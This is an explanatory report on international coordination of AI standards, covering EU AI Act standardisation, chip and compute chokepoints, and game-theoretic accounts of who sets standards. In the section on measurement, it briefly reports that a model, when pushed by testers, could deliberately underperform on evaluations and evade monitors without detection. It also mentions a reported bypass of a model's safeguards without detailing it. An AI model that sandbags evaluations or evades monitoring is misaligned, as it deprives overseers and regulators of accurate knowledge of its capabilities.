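# International coordination on AI standards among the states and companies that make chips and run computing capacity

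## What an AI standard is and who takes part in setting one

An AI standard is a written, shared specification for measuring, building, testing, securing or reporting on an AI system or its developer. It is voluntary unless a law, contract or licence makes it compulsory. Governments, standards bodies, companies and testing organisations all write standards, many of which overlap. International coordination means getting these parties to use the same standards or, failing that, to accept each other's results. Some states and companies have more influence because they make the advanced chips, run the large data centres or train the most capable models.

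Anthropic, the American company that develops the Claude models, has to deal with several sets of rules at once. In June 2026, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026), the US Commerce Department used export controls (rules that require a licence before listed goods, software or technology go abroad) to make the company withdraw its two most advanced models. The models returned on July 1, and Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* describes some of the work behind their return. After a report from Amazon showed a way around one model's safeguards, Anthropic worked with the government on a new filter that blocks the technique in over 99% of cases, and researchers from the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) ran tests. In Britain, which has no dedicated AI statute, the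 UK AI Security Institute tested another model, Claude Opus 5, on a simulated computer network, and Anthropic reported this alongside five cyber evaluations of its own.

The European Union has a statute, the AI Act. Constantin (2026) points out in *Anthropic's Dario Amodei says the AI industry must slow down* that European law had required much of the outside evaluation Anthropic's chief executive was proposing for the United States since August 2025. A Commission spokesperson repeated in September 2026 that companies must prove their services are safe to operate in the bloc, according to The Jerusalem Post's *EU demands proof of safety from AI firms*. The EU is not obliged to accept evaluation results from the United Kingdom or the United States.

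This raises the question of who can make developers and states follow a standard even when they would rather not. It also raises the question of how differing national rules can be compatible enough that a developer need not start over in each market.

### Standards, protocols, laws and licences

People use the word "standard" for documents that serve different purposes. A technical standard specifies properties of a product, often how it connects to another product. Brookings' *G7 should accept AI standards offer, but make it enforceable* (2026) gives two current examples: the Model Context Protocol, which connects models to outside tools and applications, and the Agent-to-Agent Protocol, which AI agents use to exchange messages.

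A management standard sets requirements for how an organisation works, such as who approves a release and what records the company keeps. ISO/IEC 42001, which two international standards bodies published in 2023, is the best-known one for AI. Because such standards cover procedures rather than products, a company can follow one faithfully and still release a bad model.

A testing protocol specifies how to measure something. ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020), the field's reference vocabulary, defines testing as determining one or more characteristics of an object according to a procedure. A protocol need not include a pass mark. For example, it can measure how often a model breaks into a test network, but somebody else then has to decide how often is too often.

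Under the World Trade Organization's Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade, compliance with a standard is voluntary and compliance with a "technical regulation" is mandatory, as a teaching unit from the Jean Monnet Program explains. An import that fails a technical regulation can't be sold, but one that doesn't meet a standard can be, and buyers decide whether the standard matters to them.

A licence is narrower than a law because it permits a particular company to do a particular thing, such as export a batch of chips. The authority that grants it can attach conditions or withdraw it. A developer can read a law in advance, but it has to wait for a licensing decision, and the authority may keep its reasons private.

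### How a voluntary standard becomes binding

The plainest route runs through legislation. Kerry (2024), in *Small Yards, Big Tents*, notes that international standards have no binding force of their own but that governments can adopt or adapt them into law. Trade rules push governments and standards bodies towards the international text. The WTO agreement includes a voluntary code of good practice, and standards bodies that sign up to it undertake to build on international standards except where these would be ineffective or inappropriate, as the International Trade Administration summarises it. (The agreement covers products, and lawyers can argue about whether a model that customers rent over the internet is one.)

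A standard can spread widely through procurement without new legislation. A ministry that buys AI can put a standard into the tender, and every bidder then has to meet it. Private buyers do the same by contract. ISO observes that in some industries certification is a legal or contractual requirement.

The remaining route is to make following a standard a condition of supply. A company that makes something scarce, most obviously advanced chips, can refuse to ship it to customers who do not follow the standard, or its government can refuse the export licence. The standard is still formally voluntary, since anyone may decline it and go without the product.

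Brookings offers two precedents from finance. Both were voluntary on paper but became binding through different mechanisms, and the difference matters for AI. The G7 set up the Financial Action Task Force in 1989 to write standards against money laundering, and a country that ignored them risked being blacklisted in the financial markets, which every country needed. Basel III, the set of bank-capital standards that followed the 2008 crisis, was enforced by national banking regulators, so it depended on each government's willingness to police its own banks.

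### One standard from request to market

The EU has an unusually explicit procedure for giving a voluntary document legal force. The first standard written for the AI Act, EN 18286, went through it in 2026. It covers quality management for organisations that provide AI systems.

The European legislature deliberately left the technical detail of the AI Act to standards. Since 1985, EU laws of this type have set only "essential requirements" and relied on standards for the rest, as the European Ombudsman explains. Article 17 of the Act, for example, requires providers of high-risk systems, such as those for hiring or law enforcement, to run a quality management system. The Commission asked CEN and CENELEC, two of the three recognised European standards bodies, to write the standards. Its request covers ten areas, including risk management, human oversight and cybersecurity, according to the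 European Commission's *General FAQ*. The Commission had issued an earlier version in 2023, before the Act was final, and had to revise it to fit the adopted text.

ISO/IEC 42001 already existed and covered similar topics. Smith reports in *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence* that the AI Office, the Commission's AI unit, indicated in May 2024 that the standard did not fully match the Act. The Commission explains that the standard's goals and definitions differ from those of the quality management system the Act requires. So customers may value a 42001 certificate held by a developer in Tokyo or San Francisco, but it gives the developer no special legal standing in Europe.

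A joint committee called JTC 21 did the drafting. CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18286* (2025) lists Danish Standards as the committee's secretariat. Experts from industry, academia and civil society join through their national standards bodies, while Commission officials observe but do not draft. The consumer organisation ANEC contributed from the beginning, according to CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act*. The wider set of AI Act standards ran late. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) reports that in October 2025 the technical boards asked for a small group of experts to finish the six most delayed drafts, aiming to have the key standards ready by the last quarter of 2026.

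CEN and CENELEC adopted EN 18286 on 12 July 2026. The published standard had no special legal effect at that point, so the claim in CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) that it "changes everything" was premature. A standard gains this effect when the Commission cites it in the EU's Official Journal, as Bisconti and Galisai (2026) explain in *Standards for trustworthy AI in the European Union*. The Commission reviews the text first. Its citation of EN 18286 took effect on 14 October, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*.

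Citation creates a "presumption of conformity" under EU law. If a provider follows the cited standard, authorities must presume that it meets the legal requirements the standard covers, and an authority that disagrees has to prove its case. An annex matches those requirements to clauses of the standard. Following EN 18286 is voluntary, but a provider that shows compliance in another way has to make the argument itself.

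ISO/IEC defines conformity assessment as the "demonstration that specified requirements are fulfilled". There are three types, depending on who does the assessing. In a first-party assessment, the provider checks itself and issues a declaration. In a second-party assessment, a purchaser or someone else with a user's interest does the checking. In a third-party assessment, the assessor is independent of the provider and has no user's interest, and the statement it issues is a certification. Through accreditation, an authoritative body confirms that the assessor is competent and impartial. Without accreditation, a foreign regulator has little reason to trust a certificate.

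The AI Act uses both self-assessment and outside assessors. The outside assessors are "notified bodies", which a member state designates for the purpose. There were not enough arrangements in place for them, and the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an amending law known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, made several repairs:

- Notified bodies that already assess products under certain other EU laws may, under certain conditions, assess high-risk AI in those products for 18 months from 27 July 2026.
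- Putting high-risk AI into a product does not by itself oblige the manufacturer to use a notified body, where the product's own law allows it to rely on harmonised standards.
- The Commission takes responsibility for pre-market assessment of systems under the AI Office's supervision, where the Act requires a third party. The Office mainly supervises systems that a developer builds on its own general-purpose model.

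A provider that completes the assessment and its paperwork can sell in all 27 member states. The high-risk duties do not apply until December 2027 for standalone systems and August 2028 for systems inside regulated products, and compliance will cost an estimated €29,300 per system per year (송, 2026, *EU 고위험 AI 규제 2027년 12월로 미뤘지만…유럽 기업의 미국 추격엔 여전히 부담*). The Omnibus postponed these duties partly because the committees drafting the standards had fallen behind schedule. According to its recitals, late standards and late national arrangements made the burden heavier than legislators had expected.

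Harmonisation generally means making the rules of different countries the same. In EU law, a "harmonised standard" has a narrower meaning: a European standard written at the Commission's request. Kerry notes that it overrides standards from individual member states. Such a standard aligns rules within Europe but can make them differ more from rules elsewhere. Countries that will not adopt the same rules can instead use mutual recognition, where each accepts the other's assessments or rules in place of its own.

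Who sets AI standards varies by country and organisation. According to Kerry, industry leads in the United States, and the government mostly brings the participants together through the National Institute of Standards and Technology. In China, state agencies organise companies to draft the standards. The main international bodies work by consensus among experts, companies and national delegations.

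Safety institutes, the government bodies that test advanced models, had no separate role in the EN 18286 process. They matter for frontier models, the general-purpose models at or near the highest capability available, for which Europe does not yet have a harmonised standard. Europe does have a voluntary code of practice, but it does not carry the presumption of conformity. An institute's test results are also awkward to pass from one country to another. ISO/IEC counts regulators acting for the public as second parties, and an institute arguably belongs with them, but the ISO/IEC vocabulary has no term for a second party's statement of conformity. CAISI or its British counterpart can therefore test a model thoroughly without producing a document that officials in a third country would know how to classify.

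### Compatibility, measurement and limits

Some AI standards make products work together, some make risks measurable, and some limit what anyone may build. Treating these three aims as one causes a good deal of confusion.

Compatibility standards are the easiest to agree on because they more or less enforce themselves. A company that departs from a shared protocol immediately and visibly loses its connections to everyone who kept to it. Rivals may fight over whose protocol to adopt, but once one has won, hardly anyone gains by leaving it. Companies follow protocols without any inspector, so Brookings seems wrong about them when it argues that with voluntary compliance "the outcome is only a suggestion, not a standard". The argument describes limits much better.

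Measurement is harder, partly for technical reasons. Bisconti and Galisai list random behaviour, dependence on data and immature evaluation methods among the things that make AI difficult to standardise. Companies also use their own scales. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, it rated the model "Critical" for cybersecurity under its own framework (*Safety overview*, 2026). The rating means that, given suitable tools and access, the model can find new security flaws in many well-defended systems and work out how to exploit them, without a human directing it at every stage. Anthropic sorts its protections into levels such as "ASL-3", and there is no agreed way to convert one scale into the other.

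Models can also interfere with the measurement, a problem that tests for ordinary products don't have. OpenAI found that when testers pushed Astra to evade its monitors, it could underperform on purpose in an evaluation without being detected. Still, most parties want to know what their rivals' models can do, which gives them a basis for agreement, at least until one of them starts to lose a market because of a bad score.

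Standards that set limits reverse the incentives. Suppose two states each gain 3 if both hold back from building some dangerous capability and 1 if neither does, while a state that goes ahead alone gains 4 and leaves the other with 0. Each state gains more by going ahead whatever the other does (4 rather than 3, or 1 rather than 0), so both go ahead and end up with 1. Breaches are also hard to detect because training happens inside private data centres. Competing companies that agree to hold back a product also risk breaking antitrust law, which is why Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, combined the call for a slower pace with a request for an antitrust waiver, as Constantin reports.

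Some limits are easier to adopt. The Omnibus bans AI systems intended to generate sexual images of real people without their consent. The EU could adopt this ban alone because a country gives up very little by forgoing such systems. Limits are harder to adopt when they cover capabilities that others would pay for or fear to be without. In those cases, a written specification changes little by itself, and those who want it followed need to have something that the others cannot easily get elsewhere.

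## Who makes the chips and runs the computing capacity

An American company usually designs an advanced AI chip, and a Taiwanese company manufactures it with Dutch machines and Korean or American memory. The finished chip most often goes to a data centre in the United States. Some stages of this process have so few suppliers that losing one would stop or greatly slow every later stage. These stages are chokepoints, and their suppliers have bargaining power.

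AI companies can't easily cut back on computing power, or "compute". Chips and the computing time to run them take up 54% to 62% of spending at the leading companies with available breakdowns, according to *What you need to know about AI chips*, an overview by the research group Epoch AI. ASML in lithography, TSMC in leading-edge manufacturing and Nvidia in AI chip design each have at least 80% of the world market at their stage, according to the United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026).

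### From raw materials to a finished chip

The chip supply chain begins with minerals and industrial chemicals, and governments have started to plan for some of these together with chips. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) describes Pax Silica, an American-led initiative that began in December 2025 and aims to secure supplies of rare earths (a group of metals with many uses in electronics) along with semiconductors and AI.

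Lithography machines print circuit patterns onto silicon. The most advanced kind uses extreme ultraviolet light, and only ASML, in the Netherlands, makes it. A chipmaker without these machines can use the older deep-ultraviolet type, but it must print the finest patterns in several passes, which lowers output, raises costs and makes the process riskier.

Nvidia leads in chip design, though the size of its lead depends on which chips are counted. The UN panel puts its share at 80% or more. Epoch AI estimates that the five largest designers had shipped about 20 million AI chips by the end of 2025, and that Nvidia accounted for roughly half of the units and just over 66% of the computing capacity. The difference probably comes from Google, which designs its TPU chips mainly for its own data centres. A count of chips sold on the open market would leave most of these out. Epoch's lower figure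 seems the better guide to how well the world could manage without Nvidia, and Google's output is growing fast. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, Broadcom, which supplies the TPUs, shipped about 800,000 of them in the third quarter of 2026. Their combined computing power equalled that of 2 million H100s, double the previous quarter's total. The H100, an Nvidia chip from 2022, is the usual unit of comparison.

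A company that switches from Nvidia's chips to Google's still depends on TSMC, which manufactures nearly all leading-edge AI chips, including those that Nvidia, Google, Amazon and AMD design. Most of TSMC's plants are in Taiwan, though it is also investing in plants in Arizona, Japan and Germany. These will put some production under other governments and beyond the reach of an earthquake or a blockade in Taiwan, but they will do little for a customer that TSMC refuses to supply.

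High-bandwidth memory, or HBM, consists of stacked memory chips that feed data to the processor. Samsung and SK Hynix in South Korea and Micron in the United States make most of it. It is the most expensive component of an AI chip, and Epoch AI considers it perhaps the tightest limit on production in late 2025. Good figures for each company's share are hard to find. *Which AI Bottleneck Matters Most Right Now?*, from the investor newsletter upcurious, puts SK Hynix's share at about 57% of world supply, with everything it can make in 2026 already sold.

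The last step is advanced packaging, which joins the high-bandwidth memory (HBM) to the processor. TSMC does most of this too, with a method called CoWoS. Epoch AI found that Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon together used over 90% of the world's CoWoS capacity and HBM supply in 2025, but only about 12% of advanced logic, the silicon that does the calculating. AI companies could therefore get more logic by outbidding phone and laptop makers, but they already used nearly all the CoWoS and HBM, so more of either had to come from new factories.

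### How long a replacement takes

China's attempt to build a second supply chain is the best guide to how long building one takes. The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, which gave Chinese companies a strong reason to develop substitutes. The table draws on Epoch AI's study of Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips.

| Stage | Leading supplier | Chinese replacement | Outlook |
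|---|---|---|---|
| Lithography | ASML | Domestic projects for advanced machines | Unlikely to deliver until after 2030 |
| Manufacturing | TSMC | SMIC, with about half as many transistors per square millimetre | Still about half through 2030 |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron | CXMT, two generations behind | From 30,000 wafers a month at the end of 2026 to 100,000 at the end of 2028 |
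| Chip design | Nvidia | Huawei, about four years behind | Three to four years behind until at least 2030 |

China is less independent than even these dates suggest, because Huawei has relied heavily on foreign parts. Its leading chip of 2025 contained processors from TSMC and memory from Samsung and SK Hynix, according to a teardown that Epoch AI cites. Epoch expects Huawei to make about 1.5 million AI chips in 2026 and Nvidia to make 5.9 million. Huawei's chips are also much weaker, so its output would come to 880,000 H100-equivalents, less than 4% of Nvidia's 23 million. Google's TPU shipments for a single quarter were more than twice Huawei's total for the year.

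Memory is currently Huawei's main constraint. Of the 1.5 million chips, Epoch estimates that only about 240,000 contain Chinese-made HBM. Another 750,000 use slower memory, so they suit only some of the work of running a model. The remaining 510,000 or so depend on foreign HBM, mostly from a stockpile that Chinese firms built before American controls on HBM took effect in December 2024. Epoch expects that stockpile to run out in 2026. If Huawei then had only Chinese HBM, its output could stay at around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028.

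The Council on Foreign Relations has published an even more pessimistic assessment, in an article that argues for keeping export controls on Nvidia's H200 chip. According to the article, even if Huawei increased its production a hundredfold by 2027, its output would still be less than half of Nvidia's. This roughly fits Epoch's numbers counting only Huawei chips with Chinese HBM, since Nvidia's output in 2026 is nearly 200 times as large. But it is much too pessimistic for Huawei's whole output, because Nvidia's is only about 25 times as large.

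Huawei compensates by connecting more chips. One of its current systems joins 384 of them, compared with 72 in Nvidia's standard rack, and a system with 8,192 was due in late 2026. It is unclear how well these systems perform on real work, because Huawei has not published the necessary measurements. Its software is also a handicap. The Chinese developer DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Huawei chips but could not complete a training run, even with help from Huawei engineers, and went back to Nvidia.

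However, China's prospects are better than a comparison with Nvidia can suggest. In a scenario that Epoch AI calls optimistic, Huawei would produce 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents in 2030. That is 12% to 18% of what Epoch expects from Nvidia in 2028, but more than half of what Nvidia is making in 2026. A country adding that much compute each year could train and run large models without anyone's permission, though it would have less than its rivals. Until then, China remains vulnerable. It is 2.7 times as exposed as the United States to disruptions in the supply of semiconductors generally, according to an estimate in Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*.

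### Data centres, electricity and training

Data centres are quicker to build than chip factories. Epoch AI calculates that the computing capacity of the largest data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024. In November 2026 the three largest by electrical capacity were all in the United States: Anthropic and Amazon's site at New Carlisle (about 1,037 megawatts for computing hardware), SpaceX's Colossus 2 (946) and OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene (824). For comparison, the city of San Diego uses about 800 megawatts on average. Microsoft is building a site in Wisconsin that should reach 2,263 megawatts in 2028.

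These figures come from Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026*, which relies on satellite images, permits and company statements. When the number of chips is unknown, the researchers often base their estimate on the cooling equipment they can see. Their estimate is within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80% of the time, so New Carlisle's lead over Colossus 2 is well within the margin of error. The list leaves out most sites that will draw less than about 100 megawatts when complete.

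Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, shows how weaker chips affect a whole site. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* lists it at about 81,000 H100-equivalents and 170 megawatts. It has 7% of Colossus 2's computing capacity but 18% of its electrical capacity, so on paper it needs roughly two and a half times as much power as Colossus 2 for the same amount of computing.

Electricity has no equivalent of ASML, since every country generates some, but it may still become the main limit on growth. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders et al., 2025) projects that if past trends continue, the leading system in 2030 would need 9 gigawatts, about as much as nine nuclear reactors produce. Countries with spare power and capital can therefore enter the supply chain without a chip industry, as the Gulf states have. However, Epoch AI judged in April 2026 that a long crisis in the Strait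 of Hormuz could disrupt Gulf investment in AI and slow data centre expansion, though it probably would not derail the worldwide build-up of compute.

At the last stage, developers train the models. The United Nations panel counted 59 notable models from American institutions in 2025, 35 from Chinese ones and 13 from the rest of the world. The private sector produced 91% of them. Counting models overstates how much training happens outside the United States and China, because a small model counts as much as a large one. Poleg's *Where frontier AI compute is concentrated* instead adds up the estimated computing power that went into frontier models, and finds that the two countries accounted for nearly all of it.

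### Where the computing power is

The UN panel puts 75% of the computing power of the 500 largest known AI clusters in the United States, 15% in China and 10% in the rest of the world. News reports and policy papers often repeat these figures, usually without explaining what they measure. The figures match the results of Pilz and colleagues, who compiled a dataset of some 500 AI supercomputers from company announcements, existing lists and web searches. They included a system if it was on a single campus and, when it started up, had at least 1% of the performance of the world's leading AI supercomputer. They measured computing power by adding up the chips' advertised maximum speeds.

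The researchers estimate that the dataset covers only 10% to 20% of the world's AI supercomputer capacity. Some companies publish far more than others; Google, for example, says little about where it puts its TPUs. The researchers still think the split between countries is broadly representative. Their view is more plausible for the United States than for China, where owners disclose less, and the Federal Reserve (2026) treats similar Chinese figures from Epoch as lower bounds.

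The dataset is also old for this industry, since its analysis stops in March 2025. The computing power added each quarter was growing about sixfold a year in 2023. That growth has since slowed, but Epoch AI finds that it has still been about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Epoch AI also estimated in November 2026 that total capacity had grown 2.6-fold in one year. At that pace, more than 60% of the world's AI compute is less than a year old, and the dataset includes none of it.

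Using customs records and figures for domestic production, Epoch AI estimates that 72% of the AI compute sold since 2022 ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips China makes itself. Another method with different blind spots gives nearly the same American share. China's share is less certain, partly because smuggled chips may make up around a third of its compute and customs records are a poor way to find them.

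### Who owns a chip and whose law reaches it

A chip's location determines which police and courts can reach it, but its owner may be in a second country and its user in a third. Five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned an estimated 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. Most developers of frontier models rent their compute. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* cautions that its figures describe ownership, not use. The distinction matters for sites such as Colossus 1, which SpaceXAI owns and Anthropic uses.

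Suppose that an American cloud company buys Nvidia chips for a data centre in the United Arab Emirates. TSMC makes them in Taiwan on ASML's machines, with memory from SK Hynix. Several governments could interfere, at different points and on different grounds:

- The United States can require an export licence and refuse it. Its controls can reach goods that never touch American soil, as Huawei found when they restricted its access to TSMC. It also has authority over both Nvidia and the buyer, as American companies.
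- Taiwan can use its own export rules to stop the finished chips at the border, because the factory is on its territory.
- South Korea can do the same with the memory before it gets to TSMC. Without it, there is no finished chip to ship.
- The Netherlands can refuse to let ASML export a machine. This would do nothing to the shipment in question, since TSMC already has the machines it needs, but it would limit how many chips TSMC could make in later years.
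- The Emirates can turn the chips away at customs or deny the data centre a permit or a power connection.

The American government has the widest reach because it can act at more than one stage and through companies as well as goods. The other governments rely mostly on the goods being in their territory, so their control weakens once the goods leave. Washington loses some of its advantage when chips are installed in the Emirates, which then have physical control of them. It has to work through the chips' owner, for instance by ordering it to cut off a customer.

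Customers almost anywhere can rent AI chips over the internet, and no goods cross a border when they do. Epoch AI notes that US export controls generally allow even Chinese customers to use cloud computing outside China, subject to sanctions lists and restrictions on certain uses. A government that wants to influence how people use computing capacity therefore needs rules for cloud providers and their customers as well as for chip shipments.

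## When a coalition of producers can make others follow its standard

A chokepoint gives its owner bargaining power, but it does not determine which AI standard other states and companies will follow. Political scientists have long debated how countries choose common standards. They disagree mainly about where the power to choose comes from, and a coalition of chip producers fits some of their accounts much better than others.

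### A game in which everyone wants to agree

In *Global Communications and National Power* (1991), Stephen Krasner studied how states divided the radio spectrum and connected their telephone systems. The states agreed on which outcomes to avoid but disagreed over which of several workable arrangements to adopt, because each suited some states better than others.

Game theorists call this situation the "battle of the sexes". In the table below, two blocs have each written a standard for testing AI models. The payoffs come from MathWorld's *Battle of the Sexes*, and the first number in each cell is bloc A's.

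| | B uses A's standard | B uses its own standard |
|---|---|---|
| **A uses its own standard** | 3, 2 | 0, 0 |
| **A uses B's standard** | 0, 0 | 2, 3 |

Once both blocs use the same standard, neither gains by switching alone. That makes this game easier than the one over dangerous capabilities, in which each state did better by going ahead whatever the other did. The difficulty is reaching agreement while each bloc holds out for its own text. In one equilibrium, each bloc chooses at random, insisting on its own standard three times out of five. The blocs then choose different standards 52% of the time and earn an average of 1.2 each, less than the 2 that either could have had by accepting the other's standard at once.

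A can win by moving first. If it has already published its standard, trained assessors and signed up customers, B can only adopt that standard and earn 2 or refuse and earn 0. A can also win by having less to lose from a stalemate. Suppose A's home market is so large that A earns 2.5 by using its own standard alone, while B still earns 0. A then has no reason to accept B's standard, which would bring it only 2, so B has to give way. A does this without threatening B because it has a better outside option, meaning what it can get without an agreement.

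NYU Stern's *Coordination to Technical Standards with Asymmetric Technologies* includes a model of two rival firms in which both earn lower profits if they disagree on a standard than they would under either one. That assumption is fair for protocols that connect products but less safe for testing standards, because a developer can pay to run both sets of tests and sell in both blocs.

Krasner found that relative power explained the results better than institutional design did. In radio broadcasting and remote sensing (observing the Earth from satellites), states disagreed about basic principles and some were far stronger than others. No common regime developed, and the stronger states acted as they wanted. States with more equal power did build regimes where they needed to coordinate, but fought over the terms when new technology shifted the balance of power. If this carries over to AI,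 a bloc that gains a large lead in chips may lose interest in common rules when it is most able to spread them.

### Large markets and well-organised committees

Daniel Drezner, a political scientist at Tufts University, measures power by the size of a government's home market. In a 2007 Cato Unbound essay summarising his book *All Politics Is Global*, he called a "great power concert" both necessary and sufficient for effective global governance of any transnational issue. He meant the United States and the European Union, which agree when the gains from common rules exceed the cost of changing their existing ones. That cost is highest in mature or immobile sectors such as farming, where people can't easily leave and so lobby hard to keep the rules they have.

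Drezner tested this on four subjects. The United States and the EU coordinated on the technical running of the internet because both saw large gains and few drawbacks. They also wanted stricter financial standards after the crises of the 1990s, and they worked through small clubs such as the Financial Stability Forum because consensus rules made larger institutions hard to manage. They disagreed from the start on genetically modified crops. Each promoted its own standard in forums that favored it, and the rest of the world split between them. The hardest case for Drezner was access to medicines, where campaigners won an exemption from patent rules in 2001. He argues that the United States and the EU later narrowed the exemption, partly through American trade agreements with stricter terms.

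Smaller states can block a decision in a universal body, but Drezner thinks this achieves little because the great powers can take the matter elsewhere. For example, the United States and the EU created a new organisation, ICANN, to handle internet governance when the International Telecommunication Union looked like an obstacle.

An agreement between Washington and Brussels would no longer be sufficient for AI, because China has a large market, trains frontier models and makes some of its own chips, so it can sustain a rival standard. A great-power concert is also not always necessary, since companies adopt compatibility protocols without one. Drezner's account applies better to limits on AI capabilities. In a later post for Cato Unbound, he conceded that cooperation among like-minded states is sometimes not enough, citing global warming and pandemics as examples of public goods without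 a great-power concert. A limit on dangerous AI capabilities probably belongs with these, because one large state outside the agreement could build what the others had given up.

Market size also explains little about who wins inside a standards committee. In *Setting International Standards*, Mattli and Büthe (2003) start from the same coordination game as Krasner but ask which countries' firms get to move first. They point to institutional fit, meaning that firms do well when their national standards system works smoothly with the international one. They consider this advantage largely accidental, since countries built their national systems long before global standards mattered so much.

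Büthe and Mattli later surveyed more than two thousand firms and held over two hundred interviews, and they described the results in The Regulatory Review's *The Privatization of Regulation in the World Economy* (2011). To have influence in the main international bodies, a country's firms needed to hear about new projects early and then present a common position. European institutions helped firms do this for product standards, and American institutions helped them do it for finance. Each side tended to prevail in the area where its institutions helped. Büthe and Mattli deny that influence in these bodies depends on a state's economic power.

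This finding applies to bodies that have little competition. ISO and IEC, which published ISO/IEC 42001, produced 85% of international standards for the design or performance of manufactured goods when Büthe and Mattli wrote. A state that loses an argument there has few other bodies to turn to. Frontier AI has no such dominant body yet, and a chip-producing state that dislikes a committee's text can write its own and make it a condition of an export licence. Good organisation therefore seems likely to decide what a standard contains when everyone accepts the committee, but much less likely to decide whether a reluctant state follows the standard.

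### Power from buyers

The EU makes few advanced chips, yet foreign companies follow many of its rules. Bradford (2014), in *Exporting Standards*, calls this the "Brussels effect". A company that wants European customers must meet European rules, and making one product for the whole world is often cheaper than making several versions. The EU does not have to negotiate a treaty or threaten anyone. Companies that have already paid to comply may lobby their own governments to adopt the same rules, so that domestic competitors have to pay as well.

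In Bradford's account, a government with a large market can spread its standards abroad only if it also has the expertise to write rules, the authority to punish companies that break them, and voters who want strict rules. It must also regulate something that cannot move. Consumers stay in Europe when rules tighten, but capital may leave, so strict financial rules are less likely to spread abroad. Finally, companies must find it impractical to maintain different standards for different markets. A company that can split its production will follow the strict rule in Europe and the lax one elsewhere.

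How much a market's rules influence foreign producers depends heavily on how much they sell there. The EU's rules on recyclable parts and toxic metals in vehicles influenced Japanese and Korean manufacturers, which sold many cars in Europe, but had almost no effect on American manufacturers, which sold hardly any there.

When great powers disagree, Drezner expects rival standards, while Bradford expects the stricter regulator to win whenever these conditions are present. Her reason is that a company that meets the strict rule usually satisfies the lax one too. The split over genetically modified crops seems to contradict her view, but her conditions may not be met there, because farmers can grow and ship different crops for different markets.

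Developers can vary some aspects of an AI model by market more easily than others. Training a frontier model is so expensive that a developer is unlikely to train a separate one for Europe, so a European rule about training records or risk assessment could affect the model sold everywhere. A developer can much more easily add a filter for European users, delay the European launch or skip it. Buyers' power should therefore spread rules about how developers build and document a model more effectively than rules about what the finished product may do.

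Buyers can also weaken a competing supplier. According to the IMF (2026), after some governments rejected Huawei's technology, it became less attractive to other governments, including some that the United States could not pressure directly. A coalition of large buyers might do the same to an AI supplier that ignores the coalition's standard.

### Power from suppliers

Producers of scarce goods can withhold them instead. Farrell and Newman (2019), in *Weaponized Interdependence*, explain how global economic networks allow states to coerce each other. Many networks grow unevenly, so a few hubs end up with most of the connections. Drezner (2020), in *The Uses and Abuses of Weaponized Interdependence*, defines the practice as exploiting a position in such a network to gain a bargaining advantage. In an interview with the Japan Economic Foundation, Farrell gave the dollar clearing system and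 the SWIFT payment-messaging network as examples. A state that controls such a hub can cut off a company or a whole country.

A coalition also needs legal power over the companies at the hub. Farrell, in *Weaponized Interdependence*, makes this a condition because a government has little use for a dominant company that can ignore its orders. The IMF adds that whether an input is a chokepoint depends on the target. The coercing state must control a dominant share of what the target uses, and the target must have trouble finding alternatives. An American chip could be a chokepoint for one country but not for another that already buys from Huawei.

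Suppliers can put pressure on some developers that buyers cannot. A Chinese company that serves only Chinese users has no European sales to lose, but it may still want foreign memory chips. A supplier loses leverage faster than a buyer does, because a chip keeps working after delivery, while Europe can exclude a product next year as easily as this year. Chipmakers keep some influence because customers need so many new chips each year. But refusing a sale costs the supplier revenue and gives the refused customer a reason to pay for a substitute.

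### Sole suppliers and replaceable ones

A supplier's power falls sharply when customers can replace it. In a simple example, making AI chips requires a lithography company, a foundry (a company that manufactures chips for others) and at least one of two memory makers. A group with all three types of company produces output worth 1, and any other group produces nothing.

The Shapley value, a standard measure in game theory, gives each player its average contribution over all the orders in which the players could join. Four players can join in 24 orders. A memory maker adds something only if the lithography company and the foundry have already joined and the other memory maker has not. This happens in 2 of the 24 orders, so each memory maker's value is 1/12. The lithography company and the foundry each complete the chain in 10 orders, so each has a value of 5/12.

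If a second, equally good foundry opens, there are five players, who can join in 120 different orders. The lithography company completes the chain in 64 of these orders, which gives it a share of 8/15, and each of the other four players completes it in 14, for a share of 7/60. The table includes two more cases, both with a single foundry.

| Case | Lithography company | Each foundry | Each memory maker |
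|---|---|---|---|
| One foundry, two memory makers | 5/12 (42%) | 5/12 (42%) | 1/12 (8%) |
| Two foundries, two memory makers | 8/15 (53%) | 7/60 (12%) | 7/60 (12%) |
| The memory makers act as one | 1/3 (33%) | 1/3 (33%) | 1/6 (17%) |
| Each memory maker can supply only half | 1/3 (33%) | 1/3 (33%) | 1/6 (17%) |

The original foundry loses almost three-quarters of its value when it gets a competitor. The two foundries together have 23%, compared with the 42% the original had alone. Most of the difference goes to the lithography company, which remains the only one of its kind. A government that subsidises a second foundry to escape dependence on the first would therefore become more dependent on lithography. TSMC's new plants outside Taiwan would not count as a second foundry in this example, because the same company runs them.

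Memory makers double their value if they bargain as one. Their value also doubles without any agreement if neither can supply more than half of what the others need. The second case is closer to the present market, where memory is so scarce that buyers could not replace SK Hynix this year, although they could in principle.

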